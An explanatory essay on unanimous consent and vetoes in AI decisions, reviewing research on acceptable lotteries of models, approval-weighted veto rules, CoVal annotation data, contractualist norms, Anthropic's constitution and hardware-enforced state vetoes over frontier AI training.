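In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) imagine an organisation that will release an AI system only if every stakeholder accepts it, such as a safety team, a compliance office and the people the system will affect. Each stakeholder has a minimum standard, often that the new system be at least as good as the current one by their own measure. If no single version meets every standard, a mixture of versions may, such as sending 90% of requests to a powerful but risky model and 10% to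 a more robust one.

An algorithm proposes mixtures of options to stakeholders, who answer only yes or no. It must find a mixture they all accept or prove that none exists. In one example, three people rate three options between 0 and 1 and judge a mixture by its average rating. The last column shows their ratings of a mixture that uses options 1, 2 and 3 25%, 60% and 15% of the time, respectively.

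| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No option passes by itself, because Person 2 rejects option 1, Person 3 rejects option 2 and Person 1 rejects option 3. But all three accept the mixture. For Person 1 it is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64, just above the minimum of 0.6.

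Option 2 comes closest to passing alone, since only Person 3 objects. Person 3 will accept a mixture only if it uses option 3 at least 12.5% of the time. Adding that much of option 3 to option 2 would push Person 1 below 0.6, so the mixture must also use option 1 at least as often as option 3. Person 2 prefers option 2 to both others, which limits how much of them the mixture can contain.

The algorithm isn't given the ratings, but it can find each person's limits from yes-or-no answers. It first asks Person 3 about each option alone. Person 3 rejects option 1 and accepts option 3, so the algorithm then asks about mixtures of the two. Person 3 says yes when option 3 makes up 50%, 25% or 12.5% of the mixture, and no at 6.25%. Each answer halves the range that could contain the point where Person 3 switches from no to yes. Eight answers are enough to identify that point exactly if all the ratings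 and minimums are multiples of 0.1, but it takes 15 if they are multiples of 0.01.

With three options and multiples of 0.1, the algorithm needs at most 19 answers to learn one person's limits, so the number needed to learn everyone's limits is proportional to the number of people. It can save effort by learning a person's limits only after that person rejects a proposal. But in the worst case, it has to check a new proposal with almost everybody after each rejection, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of people. A randomised version needs far fewer answers on average when people greatly outnumber options. Still, Choo and colleagues prove that the number of answers must grow at least in proportion to the number of people, which makes sense because anybody the algorithm skips might refuse.

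If no mixture of three options can pass, then even in a population of a million, some group of three or fewer people must have demands that conflict. The organisation can see from this group whose demands a new option would have to reconcile. But two or three people can also rule out every mixture for everyone else.

If no mixture is acceptable to everyone, an AI could look for the one that the most people accept. Choo and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. When everyone must accept, all the limits have to hold at once, and standard methods can check this efficiently. When some people can be overruled, the algorithm also has to work out whose limits to ignore, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each extra person. Unanimity is therefore easier to compute, but that isn't a moral reason to insist on it. A computer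 could still find a mixture that most people accept, even if it couldn't prove that no other mixture would satisfy more.

Choo and colleagues assume that people answer honestly. If Person 3 needs 0.3 but claims to need 0.38, any mixture that passes must use option 3 at least 22.5% of the time, so Person 3 benefits from lying. If Person 3 claims to need 0.4, no mixture can pass and all three people keep what they had before.

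### When should a group withhold consent?

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a group should permit when someone else will choose among them later. Each person rates the options and marks the ones they accept. The group can then consent to all, some or none of the options.

Dong and colleagues give three reasons for a group to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or another option is clearly better. The third reason applies most clearly when somebody rejects the option and everybody accepts another.

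The approval-weighted veto core deals with the first two reasons by adapting the proportional veto core. Only people who don't accept an option can help to block it. A group S of them succeeds if the options that they all prefer to it make up more than

1 − |S|/a

of the list, where |S| is the number of people in the group and a is the number who accept the option. Suppose there are 100 people and ten options. If 80 people accept an option, the other 20 can block it if they all prefer at least eight of the ten options to it. If only 50 accept it, the same 20 need to agree on just seven. Once more people reject an option than accept it, they can block it without agreeing on anything better.

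Doubling everyone's share of the veto would be a simpler way to let majorities block unpopular options, but it would also double the power of very small groups. Unlike the approval-weighted version, it can also make a blocked option permissible again when one more person who rejects it joins the vote, because the people who were blocking it become a smaller share of the total.

To deal with the third reason, Dong and colleagues add a step that compares options in pairs. If there is at least one option that everybody accepts, the combined method permits only options that everybody accepts.

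Suppose each of the three towns accepts any project that leaves it no worse off than under Q, the status quo. All three accept Q, A and C, but Town 3 rejects B, so the combined method permits every option except B. It permits Q even though every town prefers A, because it doesn't compare options that everybody accepts.

### How often people accept the same thing

Dong and colleagues tested these methods on several datasets, including one about chatbots. The chatbot data came from *CoVal* (2026), a study for OpenAI in which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues showed about a thousand people from 19 countries prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, each with four possible answers.

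| Data | Whose views | What counted as acceptance | Cases with an option everyone accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | Paid annotators | Not marking an answer as unacceptable | 175 of 319 |
| Political elections | Survey participants | Approving a candidate | 0 of 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 301 people | A positive score calculated from each person's priorities | 0 of 60 |
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 137 countries | A high enough rank, or enough agreement on dilemmas | 60 of 60 |

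In about 55% of the CoVal prompts, at least one answer was acceptable to every annotator who judged it. That is surprisingly high for contested questions, and two features of the data lowered it. Dong and colleagues left out prompts where nobody rejected any answer. Hitzig and colleagues encouraged disagreement by getting a model to suggest different views of the ideal answer and then write answers that reflected them. A developer looking for common ground could probably write answers that more people would accept.

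But few people judged each prompt. Dong and colleagues say only that the number varied, but the full data set contains 18,384 assessments of 1,078 prompts, or about 17 for each. If 4% of the public would reject an answer, 17 randomly chosen people still have an even chance of all accepting it. Among a billion users, 4% is 40 million people. Participants also had to read English, so the sample may have missed some of the strongest disagreements.

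Dong and colleagues counted an annotator as accepting every answer that the annotator hadn't marked as unacceptable. Like silence at a WTO meeting, this shows that nobody objected, which is weaker evidence of consent than a yes from each person. Annotators also had to write an explanation when they marked an answer, so some may not have reported mild objections.

If a developer needed everyone's acceptance, a single annotator could rule out every answer. One CoVal prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef, and 13 of the 14 annotators accepted an answer that set out the considerations and left the decision to the individual. The other annotator marked all four answers as unacceptable, including the one they ranked first, and explained that "we all deserve good things".

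The other data are further removed from consent. In the kidney survey, researchers had learned how much each person cared about eight features of patients. Dong and colleagues used those priorities to score 100 imaginary patients and counted a person as accepting every patient with a positive score, although nobody had said whether they accepted a particular patient. The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Each country counted as one voter, which hid disagreements within countries. In half the cases, Dong and colleagues counted a country as accepting the 20%, 30% or 40% of policies that it ranked highest, a cut-off they chose themselves. The 60 unanimous results therefore show that countries' average priorities overlap, which doesn't mean that their citizens agree.

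The CoVal data show that simple majority approval leaves some minorities unprotected. Under a proportional veto with four answers and 17 people, five people can block an answer if they all reject it and rank it last. In 50 of the 319 prompts, a rule that permitted every answer accepted by a majority let through at least one that a minority could have blocked in this way. But in 52 prompts, the proportional veto permitted an answer that fewer than half of the annotators accepted. The approval-weighted version of the veto avoids both problems by definition.

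### Six kinds of decision

An AI system's decisions differ in what happens if people refuse, who has to agree and how much anyone can gain by holding out.

| Decision | Without agreement | Who must agree | Gain from holding out | With more people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's own affairs | The user does without help | The user | Almost none | No change |
| Shared defaults | The developer's existing setting stays | All users | Small if users can change the setting | Unanimity soon fails |
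| Prohibitions | People may do everything, or nothing | Users and possible victims | Large | Somebody almost certainly refuses |
| Scarce resources | The existing division stays, or nobody gets anything | Everyone with a claim | Large | Each share shrinks |
| Irreversible steps | The system waits | Everyone it could harm | Depends on the cost of waiting | More false alarms |
| Rules for later decisions | The existing rules stay | Everyone they will govern | Smaller if nobody knows who will benefit | Representatives replace individuals |

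Consent works best for a user's own affairs. If an assistant suggests a new style for someone's private diary, only that person needs to agree, and other users can choose differently. But it can be hard to tell whether a choice affects only one person. If a navigation system sends thousands of consenting drivers down a quiet street because each wants the fastest route, it also affects residents who haven't consented.

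**Shared defaults** determine how an assistant behaves when a user hasn't asked for anything different, such as whether it takes sides on eating beef. No default will suit a billion people, but if a user can switch to a more opinionated style in a few seconds, the default barely inconveniences them and they have little reason to block it. The developer can then let users opt out easily instead of seeking unanimous consent. This doesn't help people who never find the setting. It also doesn't help when one person's choice affects somebody else, since a person who dislikes political persuasion can't turn it off in their neighbour's assistant.

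If prohibitions require unanimous consent, their effect depends on the default. If an assistant may help with any request until all users agree to forbid it, one person who wants to build a weapon can block a ban on helping to build weapons. If it may help only with requests that everyone has agreed to allow, one person can stop it from explaining contraception. Even if only one person in a million refused to agree, a system with a billion users would have about a thousand vetoes.

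The people at risk may also be absent from the conversation. In another prompt that Hitzig and colleagues describe, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without getting sued. The manager would accept an answer that explained how, but the women who apply for the jobs are not there to object. Comparing the strongest objection on each side works better here than a veto. An applicant who loses a career has a far stronger complaint than a manager who has to consider her. Complaints are harder to compare in a case like detailed advice on drug doses, which helps many patients and endangers a few. Somebody then has to judge how serious each danger is and perhaps how many people face it.

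Agreement is hardest when resources are scarce, because one person's gain is usually another's loss. Suppose ten patients need the same kidney. If it will go to waste unless they all agree, each should prefer a lottery with a 10% chance to getting nothing. But if the existing rule would give the kidney to the patient at the top of the waiting list, that patient has good reason to refuse. Mixing options doesn't always help, either. Choo and colleagues give a second example, in which two people want different options and each will accept a mixture only if it uses theirs at least 60% of the time, so no mixture satisfies both. Payments can help when people are sharing something like computing time, since those who need it less can sell their share. But people can sell only what they have, so somebody must first decide how to divide it.

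A veto is most useful for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Suppose three people independently review such a step, and each recognises a disastrous one 95% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 5% of the time. If each has a veto, one disastrous step in 8,000 gets through, while 86% of safe steps still pass. With twenty reviewers, 36% of safe steps would pass. A few vetoes provide most of the protection, as long as the reviewers don't share blind spots, as three copies of one AI system probably would. But waiting can also do irreversible harm. A system that controls a dam during a flood can't wait for every village downstream to agree, so people have to settle in advance what it may do.

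That is one reason to seek agreement on **rules for later decisions**. A household that doesn't know whether it will be upstream or downstream of the next flood might accept a rule for opening the dam, as Buchanan and Tullock hoped. But people can often predict how a rule for AI will affect them. A publisher knows it will gain from strict limits on copying, and a start-up that trains models knows it will lose. A billion people would also have to negotiate through representatives, who may trade off the interests of the people they represent before the negotiations begin.

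### Negotiated norms and imagined agreement

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nevertheless think that agreed rules are a better aim for AI than adding up everyone's preferences. They propose that the people affected by each kind of system negotiate its norms, so that a self-driving car follows the rules of the road and an assistant avoids harming others while it helps its user. Many systems could then serve different purposes within shared limits. Some of those limits might be vetoes. For example, copyright holders could block AI copies of their work even if most users would enjoy them.

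One objection to relying on consent is that people won't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that if a system barely affects outsiders, groups that disagree can each run their own and lose only the benefits of sharing one. They also argue that people will find it easier to agree on norms than on a way to compare everyone's preferences, and that where negotiation would be too slow or expensive, a system could follow norms people would hypothetically agree to.

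This answer is convincing for systems with few side effects, but those systems need agreement least. When a system seriously harms outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. The people doing the harm may prefer having no standards, and so can demand large concessions for accepting any. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the terms to be fair, perhaps ones that nobody could reasonably reject, but somebody still has to judge which terms are fair. The claim that norms are easier to agree on is also less persuasive if the alternative is a legislature, which can settle by majority vote how to weigh people's interests.

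In 2025, Sydney Levine, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed a way to apply hypothetical agreement, which they called "resource-rational contractualism". An AI system can't hold a negotiation before every decision, and even simulating one takes time. The system would instead approximate what the parties would agree to, using quick methods such as familiar rules where those are good enough and more careful reasoning where they aren't. A delivery robot, for example, could join the back of a queue by default, but might think harder about whether to let an injured person go first.

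The main difficulty is that the robot would be predicting an agreement that nobody in the queue could refuse. By Dworkin's argument, the prediction has force only if good reasons support it. Different models of bargaining also predict different agreements. One standard model, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains and picks the option with the largest product. Of the two projects that harm none of the towns, it would select A, whose product is 4 × 3 × 1 = 12, compared with 6 for C. Under a model that compares only the smallest gains, the two would tie. Whoever chooses the model therefore has some influence over whether Town 3 gets 1 unit or 6. This matters less for minor choices that people can correct afterwards, as when somebody in the queue tells the robot to move back.

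Anthropic takes a less formal approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models. Where ethical traditions disagree, Anthropic asks Claude to give special weight to cooperation, compromise and conduct that a wide range of people would find acceptable. It wants people with very different beliefs to have good reason to welcome Claude, but says this doesn't mean pleasing everyone or never taking a position. The constitution also sets a few limits that no user can remove.

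Broad acceptability is much easier to achieve than unanimity, and a single person who objects to every answer can't prevent it. But it doesn't protect that person, and a company decides what counts as broad enough. More seriously, it may favour whatever most people already believe. In a country where most people accepted slavery, an assistant that tried to be widely acceptable might have avoided condemning it. The constitution partly addresses this because it refers to how moral traditions would develop if their followers reflected on them, as well as to present opinion. The assistant could then condemn slavery, but it would be relying on a prediction of what people would come to accept instead of on what they do accept.

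### A veto for each major state

Governments might use vetoes to control the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Under the most demanding version, each major state could block the others from training a more powerful system. Such a veto would need to be enforced. In *Part III* of a report on AI chips and international security, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss adding a secure processor to AI chips that could verify how people use the chips and, in some versions, enforce rules. To protect against abuse, they consider requiring a consensus of approvers to change those rules, with a supermajority as an alternative.

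They also describe how two blocs that distrust each other might share the hardware. Each bloc would make its own security processor, both processors would check everything, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The aim is to let each bloc trust chips it didn't make alone. This suggests that hardware could enforce a mutual veto, since neither side could change the rules by itself.

The default determines what such a veto would protect. Suppose five states must all agree, and each has an independent 90% chance of approving any proposal. They will all approve it 59% of the time. If the chips block any larger training run until all five approve, the other 41% of proposed runs won't happen, including some that might have led to useful medicines. If the chips allow everything until all five approve a restriction, 41% of proposed restrictions will fail, including some that might have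 prevented a disaster. Aarne and Petrie also discuss letting rule changes expire, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. Any state that preferred the baseline could then restore it by refusing to renew the current rules, as with the fishing villages' yearly limit.

It is also unclear why the leading state would join. A government that expects to build the most powerful system first would give its rivals the power to stop it. It might still agree if it feared an accident, or feared that rivals would attack its data centres before it finished. But its consent would achieve little if it could break the rules in secret. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose overseeing chip factories, keeping a registry of the relevant chips and data centres, and having national intelligence agencies look for violations. They accept that some people would probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing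 power, but expect the scheme could govern the most powerful models.

Even if a state veto worked perfectly, governments would hold it. It could stop one country from imposing a dangerous system on the others, and vetoes are best at preventing that kind of grave and irreversible harm. But a government could approve a system that many of its citizens would refuse, and people in countries without a veto would have no say.
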